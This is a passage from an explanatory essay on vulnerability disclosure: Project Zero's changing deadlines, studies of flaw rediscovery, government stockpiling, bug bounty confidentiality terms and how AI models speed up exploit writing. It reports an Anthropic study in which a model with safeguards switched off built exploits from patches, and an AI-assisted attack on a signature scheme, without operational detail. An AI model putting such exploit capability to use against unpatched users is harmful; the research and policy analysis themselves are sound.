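By 2025 the team was worried about a different delay. Many products contain components that somebody else maintains, such as the code that decodes a photo on a phone. The maintainer may have a fix ready that the phone maker has not yet shipped. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". In a trial that began on 29 July 2025, Project Zero started to announce, within a week of each report, who had received it, which product it concerned, when it was sent and when the 90 days would end. The announcement contains no technical details, but it warns the companies that depend on the component and brings some public pressure forward from day 90 to day 7. Schneier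 (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about it. Attackers do learn which product is worth searching, though they gain little from this when the software is as heavily studied as Windows or the Linux kernel.

The trial also produced a public record of how long vendors take. The page on which Google Project Zero (2026) tracks its reports shows 46 flaws reported in 2026 that had reached day 90 by 3 November:

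| Time to close the report | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 15 |
| 31 to 60 days | 6 |
| 61 to 90 days | 16 |
| 91 to 104 days | 3 |
| Still open | 6 |

Vendors met the deadline in 37 cases, or 80%. Repairs clustered between days 61 and 90, as the model predicts for a vendor that uses the time it is given. Release schedules could explain part of this clustering, though, since Samsung closed five reports on one day in October and Adobe closed three on one day in April. All three late repairs arrived within the 14-day extension. The record has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, so it can't show how long vendors would otherwise have taken.

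Five of the six flaws still open were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Project Zero evidently lists its employer's failures along with everyone else's, which partly answers the complaint that Google polices its competitors. But Google still missed the deadline, even though it invented the deadline, supports it publicly and has ample money.

### The deadlines of 2026

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have cast doubt on the 90-day deadline by making flaws faster to find and exploit. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) reports that the researcher Himanshu Anand declared the 90-day policy dead in May 2026. He questioned whom the window still protected, saying that AI could turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

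Project Zero changed its rule on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Under the new policy, "Full X", it publishes a vulnerability X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. X is 90 now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy removes the extra month for installing the patch and the 14-day extension.

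Full 90 is close to the rule that the team tried in 2020 and gave up because vendors didn't patch any sooner. A vendor that patches on day 83 gets seven days before the details appear, and one that patches on day 10 gets 80. Under 90+30, both would get 30. If vendors behave as they did in 2020, this incentive to patch early will again do little, and any faster patching will have to come from the cuts to 60 and 30.

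The team's reasons are mostly about attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. Attackers are more likely to find a flaw during the embargo, and once a patch is out, they can use it to work out the flaw almost immediately. A month of silence after the patch therefore hides little and may give users a false sense of safety.

The remaining reason is that Project Zero no longer has time to argue with each vendor about whether a repair is complete, because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under Full X, that question doesn't affect the publication date. This also makes the threat of publication more believable, because a vendor has nothing left to negotiate. The policy still makes exceptions for flaws already under attack, flaws whose details others have published, and cases where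 the vendor asks for publication. Hardware flaws may still get more time.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and uses them to search for flaws in other people's software, announced on 16 November that it would shorten its own disclosure deadline from 90 days. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. If the maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the policy doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed, and the company will agree separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

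OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had the same expectation but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it predicted that its models would find more flaws, and more complex ones, and argued that maintainers might therefore need longer. It left its timelines open-ended. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 2025) doesn't commit to strict publication dates, and OpenAI normally waits for the vendor's consent. It can still publish if, for example, the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

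| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 30 or 45 days, depending on severity | No fixed time |
| After a patch | The date stays the same | Full technical details usually wait 30 days | Publication usually waits for consent |
| Extra time | Rarely, for hardware | 14 days on request, if the vendor is making progress | Open-ended |
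| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, under a wider Google policy | 7 days, with 7 more on request | OpenAI may publish |

The two companies with deadlines disagree about severity. Project Zero ignores it when setting dates, arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but users' expected losses depend on both. In the worked example, a flaw that did twice the damage at every stage would have a best deadline of about 42 days instead of 60. Project Zero's practical argument is stronger. It reports only flaws it considers serious, and a rule based on severity would give vendors something new to dispute.

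Anthropic also still waits a month after a patch before publishing the details, a practice Project Zero has dropped. The delay now mainly hinders attackers who lack the tools or patience to work out the flaw from the patch, and that group is probably shrinking.

Under OpenAI's policy, the vendor is closer to the first row of the original example, with no deadline, although it can't be certain that OpenAI will stay silent. Having no deadline allows flexibility when a repair involves many organisations. In October 2026 OpenAI described a two-month response to flaws in PHP, the language that runs many websites. Under a 30-day rule, the details would have come out about halfway through. But long embargoes are risky because others may find the same flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that during the same episode the security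 company Wiz independently found both flaws, one of which another team had found with an OpenAI model. Under its plan from that month, OpenAI would revisit the timeline if a flaw leaked, attackers used it or a stalled repair put users at greater risk. The plan sets no number of days, and OpenAI was still asking maintainers and researchers how long the window should be.

### Maintainers who can't keep up

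Deadlines are getting shorter while maintainers are receiving more reports than ever. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, who works there, said security teams were already well past the point where they could simply patch faster.

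The vendors that Project Zero consulted had related fears. They worried that a sudden switch would hand unfixed flaws to attackers, that they would have to repair Project Zero's findings before more severe ones from other people, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. The 30-day row of the example illustrates the last of these. If a backlog made each patch four times as expensive, the vendor there would miss any deadline shorter than 76 days. The example includes only one flaw, so it doesn't cover the concern about priorities. When the same engineers have many flaws to fix, a deadline on some of them can speed up those repairs and leave users worse off overall. Project Zero's staged schedule mainly addresses the fear of a sudden switch.

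Natalie Silvanovich, an engineer at Project Zero, wrote in reply to Hutchins that every flaw the team reported to a volunteer-maintained project in 2026 was fixed in under 30 days, except one that took 31. The team's public record is consistent with this. It lists five closed reports for the Linux kernel and four for FreeType, a library that draws text on screens, and they took between 0 and 31 days.

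But nine reports are a light load, many Linux developers have employers who pay them for the work, and Project Zero's reports are unusually thorough. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Those numbers don't give a failure rate, because some reports were only days old and 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. They do suggest that a project's speed in handling one careful report from Project Zero is a poor guide to its speed when many reports are waiting.

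Under the model, volunteers should be the slowest to patch, because they sell nothing and bear little of their users' losses. In Silvanovich's figures from Project Zero's record, they are among the fastest, so they must have other motives, such as pride in the code or a sense of duty to its users. A threat of publication adds little to those motives, and a volunteer who comes to resent it can leave the project.

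Making flaws easier to fix is a better way to help maintainers. Anthropic says it will include a candidate patch where it can and try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys defended the shorter deadlines, saying "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". He is right that attackers don't wait for maintainers, but publishing an unpatched flaw helps users only if it leads to an earlier patch or lets them protect themselves in the meantime.

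The cut to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 will give the first real indication of whether a publication deadline makes vendors repair flaws faster. Project Zero still plans to track repairs. At their 2026 pace, vendors would have missed a 60-day deadline for 25 of the 46 flaws.

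## Whether a secret flaw stays secret

Any publication deadline depends on a guess about how soon someone else will find the same flaw. If nobody else ever would, the finder could best protect users by saying nothing, because publishing starts attacks that silence would have prevented. Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, made this argument in 2004, and researchers have since tried to measure how often people rediscover flaws.

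### When silence would be better

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares two scenarios. In the first, an honest researcher finds a flaw, and the vendor publishes it together with a patch. Attackers learn of it that day and break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch, causing harm *C*. In the second, a criminal finds the flaw first and uses it quietly with a few associates, causing harm *S* before somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a patch and the public attacks follow as before, so the total harm is *S* + *C*.

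A researcher who discloses a new flaw therefore causes a cost of *C* for certain. A researcher who stays silent causes no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the probability of that is *p*, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

*p* × (*S* + *C*) > *C*

The secret attacks must do more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much harm as the public ones. If *p* is 50%, they must do more harm than the public ones, and if *p* is 10%, more than nine times as much. Rescorla thought the secret phase was probably less harmful, because such secrets seemed to leak within about a month, while many machines stayed unpatched long after disclosure.

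Rescorla then tried to estimate *p*. If researchers were using up the flaws in a program, they should find new ones less often as the program ages. He looked for this decline in a public database of flaws and found little sign of it, except among flaws introduced in 1999. If the supply is practically unlimited and people find flaws in random order, two people will almost never find the same one, and *p* is close to zero.

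On the reading most favourable to disclosure, half of a program's flaws are found within about two and a half years. Every flaw is then found eventually, but silence still delays the harm. Economists usually give later harm somewhat less weight. If that weight falls by 3% a year, discovery by a criminal would have to do 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher before disclosure was worthwhile. At 12% a year, it would have to do 52% more.

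Rescorla admitted that his data were poor and didn't claim to have proved that looking for flaws is useless. He also left out the benefit that matters most to Schneier, which is that embarrassment pushes vendors to write safer software. He explained in a footnote that he set it aside because nobody had good data for it. Arora and colleagues later showed that publicity speeds up patches, a related but different effect.

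### Ozment's count

When Rescorla summarised the argument on a cryptography mailing list that June, Simon (2004) replied that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Andy Ozment, a researcher at Cambridge, looked for evidence of this.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to count how often people independently found the same flaw. The bulletins sometimes credit more than one finder, and he checked that these finders had worked separately by reading their advisories or emailing them. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. The true figure was probably higher, since the count includes only people who reported the flaw while Microsoft was still working on a patch and whom Microsoft chose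 to credit.

Ozment also explained why discovery isn't random. People use similar tools, and only a small part of a program may matter for security. When somebody discovers a new type of flaw, others search popular products for more examples.

He also tested the claim about supply, using an old release of the operating system OpenBSD. People had found 39 flaws in it over 30 months, and two statistical models that fitted the data implied that only about 4 to 11 remained. He acknowledged that models with no decline in the rate of discovery might fit as well. *Milk or Wine* (2006), a larger study he wrote with Stuart Schechter, found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's older code did fall over time, but that the decline started later and was slower than in his earlier study.

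This is enough to reject a value of *p* near zero, but even at 7.7%, secret attacks would have to do twelve times as much harm as public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile. The 7.7% covers only the months it takes to write a patch, though, and a finder who stays silent may leave the flaw in place for years.

### The chance of rediscovery over time

Suppose each flaw has a yearly chance *r* of rediscovery and the risk is the same every day. The chance that it stays secret for a year is 1 − *r*, so the chance that someone finds it within *T* days is

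1 − (1 − *r*)^(*T*/365)

Two teams published estimates of *r* in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), put it at about 5.7%, or 1.4% over 90 days. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found much higher rates. Their July version put the top of the range at 20%, or 5.4% over 90 days. In October they corrected errors in the data, such as duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically, and the range became 10.8% to 21.9%.

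| Flaws | Yearly rate | 90 days, by the formula | 90 days, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's collection | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Chrome browser | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

The studies differ so much because they counted different events. Ablon and Bogart studied a private group's collection of just over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and asked how often the flaws behind them became public. Skilled people had chosen these flaws for use in attacks. Herr and colleagues began with 2,679 flaws already reported to the makers of Chrome, Android, Firefox or OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), and asked how often a second party reported the same one. People often find such flaws with software that feeds a program junk input until it crashes, and two people with similar tools tend to get the same crash.

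Both data sets have gaps. Ablon and Bogart had full dates for only about 127 flaws, and the collection remains secret, so nobody else can check it. Their 5.7% rediscovery rate is a median across one-year periods, with a larger standard deviation of 6.8 points. They also estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which at a constant risk would mean losing about 13.5% of exploits each year. Part of the difference between the two rates may arise because the group's own researchers sometimes made a flaw public, which ended the exploit's use without anyone rediscovering the flaw.

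Herr and colleagues counted duplicate discoveries using vendors' records, which can miss some. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, a serious flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014 after it had been in the code for years. Some of the duplicates they did count may not have been independent discoveries, since researchers watch where others are having success.

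Neither team could count the people who find a flaw and keep it secret. According to The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the RAND study counted only flaws that became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about those that other states and criminals hold in secret. Herr and colleagues' duplicates have the same limitation, because they all came from people willing to report. An ordinary bug hunter working on popular software should probably expect a rediscovery rate closer to Herr and colleagues', while a spy agency with a carefully chosen exploit should expect one closer to RAND's. Both should adjust that rate upward to account for people who find the flaw and don't report it.

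The table also shows that the formula fails for Chrome and Android, where more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder after one month and 9.5% after three. A 30-day embargo would therefore have avoided only about a quarter of the rediscoveries that happened within 90 days, compared with about two-thirds under the formula. Some of this early bunching occurs because few people report a flaw once a patch is out. But if the rest is real, the cuts to publication deadlines in 2026 will prevent fewer collisions than the formula's constant rate suggests.

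### What AI has changed

In April 2026, Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. A staff member who handled such reports told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand had this experience in mind when he declared the 90-day deadline dead that May, and he asked how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet.

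A Linux flaw called Dirty Frag came to light a few weeks later. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

These cases show that a flaw can have many finders at once and that even a five-day embargo can fail, but not how often either happens. Anand and others wrote about them because they were striking, and an embargo that holds attracts no attention. The flaw in the shop may also have been unusually easy to find. The chance of a second finder seems to depend on severity. In figures that the bug bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the most severe flaws had a second finder 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next level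 down. In the case of Dirty Frag, another team had published a serious Linux flaw the week before, which may have led people to search the same code.

Rediscovery doesn't always end an embargo, either. It didn't for the PHP flaws that Wiz also found. The outcome depends on whether the second finder is willing to wait. Google's rise in duplicate reports is broader evidence than any one case, but repeating Herr and colleagues' count on records from 2026 would be better.

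There are better measurements of what happens after a patch. Working back from a patch to an attack used to take an expert days or weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do it. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users haven't patched.) The strongest model in the test, Claude Mythos Preview, worked without human help:

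| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Patches from which the model triggered the flaw | 14 | 18 |
| Patches from which it built a full exploit | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla adds each Firefox fix to its public source code before it ships the version that contains it, and the median wait for the patches in the test was 19 days. An attacker with this model could therefore have had a working exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, even though the model had no Windows source code.

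The team works for Anthropic, and it switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The Firefox exploits ran against one component of the browser, not the whole program, and a real attacker must also find targets, reach them and avoid detection. The publicly available models did much worse, producing two Firefox exploits at most. But the checks were strict. For example, they tested whether an attack worked on the old version and failed on the patched one. The test is therefore good evidence that writing the exploit no longer takes much time or money.

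AI therefore affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. In an invented example, suppose public attacks on a flaw would cost 100 and *p* is 20%. Disclosure is the better choice if secret attacks would cost more than 400. If AI doubles *p* to 40%, that threshold drops to 150. But if quicker exploits also triple the cost of public attacks, the threshold rises to 450, and the case for disclosure is slightly weaker than before. Faster discovery therefore doesn't automatically favour publication. Rescorla noted that quicker attacks would make disclosure less attractive and automatic patching would make it more so. One of Microsoft's faster update services forces Windows devices to restart on day 11, which is no longer fast enough.

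A different argument concerns who finds a flaw first. In an October 2026 game-theory paper, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park model hackers who choose which systems to examine. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell them and usually gain more. "Closed" systems are harder or riskier to examine than "open" ones because the maker hides how they work or threatens researchers. A hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their skill compared with everyone else who chose the same system.

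Hackers avoid systems that many others are already examining, and only those who expect a large reward will make the effort to examine a closed one. Those people are more often malicious. Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers, attackers are more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. Hackers' incentives, as well as engineering, therefore give some support to Kerckhoffs's old advice against relying on secrecy.

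The proof requires that some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost. It also covers only who finds a flaw first, not the attacks that follow publication, which are Rescorla's whole objection. It is therefore a better argument against hiding how a system works than against keeping quiet about a particular flaw. If AI makes closed systems easier to examine, honest researchers may return to them, which would shrink the difference that Park and Park describe.

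### Governments that keep flaws

An embargo lasts weeks or months, but a government may keep a flaw secret for years to spy on people who use the product. The chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, and 67% at 20% a year. Even a low rate can add up across a collection. If an agency held 50 flaws, each with an independent 5.7% annual risk of discovery, others would find about three a year on average, and the chance of their finding none in a given year would be only about 5%.

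In the United States, officials weigh these risks in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Ablon and Bogart describe two reasons to keep a flaw secret. If a product has many flaws, fixing one does little to protect its users, and if the flaw is very hard to find, nobody else is likely to have it. They also give an argument for disclosure, which is that the chance of rediscovery is never zero and the harm could be severe. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if RAND's figures match the agencies' own experience, the benefits of prompt disclosure are relatively low. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery rates as high as his team's, the government should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each decision more closely.

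The public can't tell who is right about the flaws the government actually holds, because outsiders don't know what they are. The Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed some of them. Someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in one leak. Herr and colleagues mention this 20% but warn against relying on it, because the five are an unknown share of the agency's collection.

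The same leak contained EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, a month before the exploit became public. WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded money, used it 59 days after the patch and spread through machines that still lacked it. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* cites WannaCry and a second attack, NotPetya, as examples of the harm caused by leaving such flaws unpatched. The formula doesn't cover theft, which is how the NSA's secret got out. Even if rediscovery is very rare, someone can steal the whole collection at once.

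Earlier disclosure would have given users longer to install the patch, though some still wouldn't have installed it. It would also have cut off whatever intelligence the NSA was gathering with the flaw, and outsiders can't judge how valuable that intelligence was.

Some governments collect flaws from other people's reports. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The state may therefore hear of a flaw well before a patch exists, and a Chinese researcher who finds one can't report it to a coordinator abroad.

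In Germany, a July 2026 draft from the interior ministry would require the federal cybersecurity agency (BSI) to pass flaws, including zero-days, to the foreign intelligence service (BND), according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers that relies on German press reports. Researchers report to the BSI because its job is defence, and the bulletin warns that they may stop if their reports also supply a spy agency. That is a prediction, and parliament had not yet considered the draft, but the incentives clearly conflict. Someone like Ruth Beale reports a flaw to get it fixed, while a state that can use the flaw until then has a reason to want the repair delayed.

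### HAWK and the December findings

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed so that quantum computers couldn't forge its signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a method that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

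Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users for secrecy to protect, and *C* in Rescorla's inequality was close to zero. Publication stopped a weak design from becoming a standard and let other cryptographers check the result.

The findings that became news in December were different because they concerned encryption already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that US officials urged a faster move to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

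In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Anthropic had continued to publish some research, releasing four other papers on 30 November about encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers judged that the attack in one of them didn't break the current US standards.

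The case for secrecy is stronger for a weak encryption method than for an ordinary software flaw. No vendor can fix the method with one patch, because it is built into many products and both ends of a conversation have to change. Replacing it could take years, and if the weakness were published, attackers would have the details throughout. Someone who had recorded encrypted messages could also read them later, however quickly everyone switched.

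Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The cost of the HAWK attack supports this, since many governments could spend $100,000 on a similar search if they had a comparable model, and they now know there is something to find. Nobody has measured how often flaws of this kind are rediscovered, and the figures for browsers and phones are a poor guide.

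The restrictions also leave outsiders unable to check the findings. A bank deciding how urgently to replace its encryption has to trust two companies and the government. The NSA has conflicting duties, because it protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. It may have asked for a pause to protect users, to preserve its own access, or both, and no one can tell which from the public reports. A summary that named the affected methods and set a date for fuller publication would help users plan without revealing the technique, though attackers would also learn where to look.

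## Reporting programmes, bug bounties and confidentiality terms

Most finders have less leverage than Project Zero or Anthropic. They fill in a form on a company's website, and the company decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, when to fix it and often whether the finder may tell anyone else. Companies set up these programmes to get more reports, and many pay finders for them. The programme's terms determine whether a finder can still threaten to publish.

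### What happens to a report

Suppose that Norwick, the invented lock maker, ran such a programme and Ruth Beale reported her flaw through it. Somebody would first check the scope, the list of products and types of flaw that the company agrees to consider. If door controllers aren't on the list, the company won't consider her report, however serious the flaw. An organisation with no programme is harder still to reach. HackerOne offers to pass reports on to such organisations, but closes a report as "informative" if nobody replies within 30 days. Companies use the same label for reports that they don't think describe a vulnerability.

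Triage comes next, and many companies pay the platform's staff to do it. Plantin and Hurel (2025), in *The platformization of cybersecurity*, interviewed 13 people who had run programmes. One of them called the volume of irrelevant reports the worst problem. Triagers have to reject most reports, and they sometimes reject valid ones. If they tell Beale that her report is a duplicate, she usually can't check, because the earlier report is confidential.

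A flaw's severity rating determines how soon the company looks at the flaw and how much it pays the finder. Because the payment rises with the rating, neither the company nor the finder is a neutral judge of severity.

A valid report can stall before the flaw is fixed. The programme's manager has to find the team that owns the faulty product and persuade it to act. One manager in Plantin and Hurel's study reported an unprotected internal document, and its owner replied that it didn't matter because people didn't have the link. Another described engineers who insist that a flaw is somebody else's responsibility. Managers respond by holding teams to internal repair deadlines or taking old flaws to the board. At one company, even a 90-day target took "a bit of a battle" with the developers. The manager and the outside finder often both want the flaw fixed, and a finder's deadline can help the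 manager win the internal argument.

Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff should write to the finder at least monthly. They may pay part of an award at triage and the full amount after 30 days, even if nobody has confirmed the fix. GitLab publishes the flaw 90 days after the patch. Many programmes promise finders less. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* leave each payment to the company's discretion and reserve public recognition for the first person to report a valid flaw.

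The last step is permission to publish. Managers told Plantin and Hurel that hackers often open a report by saying they will publish in 90 days, and that companies respond by asking to see the draft blog post and suggesting changes. So hackers in at least some programmes can still threaten to publish. But Plantin and Hurel found several of their interviewees through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites, so the sample probably leans towards companies that run their programmes well.

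### How payment became normal

Netscape offered rewards for flaws in a test version of its browser in October 1995. Few companies copied it, and for years the more regular buyers were brokers. The security firm TippingPoint founded the Zero Day Initiative in 2005, and Trend Micro now owns it. The initiative buys flaws from finders, protects its own customers against them and reports them to the vendor. It promises in its rules never to keep a flaw quiet because the vendor doesn't want to fix it, so flaws sold to it still have a publication deadline.

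Google and Facebook started large bug bounty programmes around 2010, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd soon began to run programmes for other companies. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited vetted hackers to test some of its public websites. The programme, called "Hack the Pentagon", produced 138 valid reports in under a month and cost about $150,000, half of it in bounties. The department estimated that a conventional outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. In September 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered every civilian federal agency to publish a policy for receiving reports, but did not require agencies to pay for them.

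Paying for reports can be good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that Google spent about $580,000 over three years on 501 bounties for Chrome, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. The paid reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Google's advisories and 24% of those in Mozilla's, at a cost that compared well with hiring full-time researchers. However, both companies had skilled staff to act on the reports, which many organisations that buy a bounty programme lack.

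Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, estimated from HackerOne's data that raising bounties by 10% increases the number of valid reports by only 1% to 2%. Most finders earn little, since a few people collect most of the money. Many finders work partly for reputation, so a slightly larger bounty may not make up for a ban on publication.

### Money and silence

In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference, the technology lawyer Albert (2025) argued that bounty platforms are undoing the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, in which finders stay silent only for a time. Some programmes now accept a report only if the finder agrees to confidentiality terms that can prevent publication forever, even if the company never fixes the flaw. Albert thinks some of these terms are unenforceable and wants platforms and companies to ban them. Schneier (2025), in *Legal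 Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, agreed with the criticism and repeated his 2007 view that private reporting works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

The terms are as strict as Albert suggests. *The Disclosure Gap* (2026) compared the five platforms' rules as of March. It was written by an anonymous researcher who takes part in programmes on all five. The table updates the HackerOne row with the rules that took effect on 27 July.

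| Platform | When a finder may publish without the company's consent | How long secrecy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | After 180 days of unanswered requests, unless the programme's policy forbids it | Indefinitely |
| Bugcrowd | Never | Indefinitely |
| Intigriti | Never, and the platform must also consent | Indefinitely |
| YesWeHack | Never | Indefinitely |
| Zerocopter | Never while the agreement lasts | Five years after the agreement ends |

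Many companies do consent to publication, and HackerOne's default setting makes a resolved report public within 30 days if neither side objects. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programmes, but the company still has to approve each publication. If a programme's terms don't address disclosure or are ambiguous, the finder must assume that publication is forbidden. The rule also covers rejected reports, so a company can tell Beale that her finding isn't a vulnerability and still forbid her to show it to anyone who might disagree.

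HackerOne's last resort for finders has become weaker. The earlier version of its *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* let a finder publish if 180 days passed and the company was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline. Under the July version, the finder can use the last resort only if the company ignores a formal request for 180 days while the finder follows up at least every 30 days, so a company can now keep the report secret by answering "no". Finders can make the request only after the company closes the report, so a company can also prevent the 180-day period from starting by leaving the report open. The new version extends the last resort to programmes that require mutual agreement, where, according to *The Disclosure Gap*, a company's silence used to keep a report private.

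Platforms can enforce these terms without going to court. Bugcrowd gives a researcher four penalty points for unauthorised disclosure and three for threatening it. Four points lead to a temporary suspension, and five or more lead to a ban. Beale's only leverage over Norwick was her statement that she would publish on 2 June, which could count as misconduct on Bugcrowd.

Finders can refuse the terms. In 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh found a serious flaw in the Mac version of Zoom, the video-calling program. He turned down a bounty because it came with a non-disclosure agreement, waited 90 days and published his findings. Zoom fixed the flaw amid bad press. But refusing may leave a finder with no way to report. Rogers tried to email reports about the software framework Next.js and the login company Okta, and says both would accept security issues only through their bounty programmes.

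The strictest confidentiality terms probably apply to the best researchers. Private programmes admit researchers by invitation, and those on HackerOne forbid disclosure by default. HackerOne tells people who intend any form of public disclosure not to join them. *Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) describes private programmes as getting fewer but potentially better reports than public ones. One manager in Plantin and Hurel's study immediately invited anyone who did well in the public programme into the private one, as a sign of appreciation.

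Uber used its bug bounty programme to hide a data theft. In November 2016 two hackers told the company that they had downloaded the data of about 57 million riders and drivers, and they demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its HackerOne programme and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The FTC was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach. The public learned of the theft a year later, after Uber had a new chief executive.

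In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The verdict doesn't make an ordinary bounty or confidentiality agreement illegal. The hackers had stolen data and extorted a payment, which isn't good-faith research, and Sullivan's crime was hiding this from a regulator. The FTC's legal powers allowed prosecutors to treat the silence as obstruction, but a company that conceals a reported flaw usually has no such investigation to obstruct.

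Supporters of programmes reply, largely rightly, that without them many of these reports wouldn't exist, nor would the legal permission to look for flaws. Before 2016, an outsider who tested the Pentagon's websites risked prosecution, and without the programme launched that year, the 138 flaws it found might have gone unfixed. A finder who would never have published gives up nothing by signing confidentiality terms, and users still get the repair.

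A programme can permit research without requiring researchers to keep their findings confidential. The 2020 federal order requires agencies to promise not to pursue good-faith researchers, and it forbids them to restrict publication beyond asking for a reasonable time to respond. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, pays nothing under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* but still asks finders not to discuss even resolved flaws without its consent. Payment by itself seems to strengthen the check modestly by bringing in reports. The confidentiality terms weaken it, and companies could drop them and keep paying. The platforms don't publish how many valid reports the terms have suppressed, so the number is unknown.

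### More reports than anyone can fix

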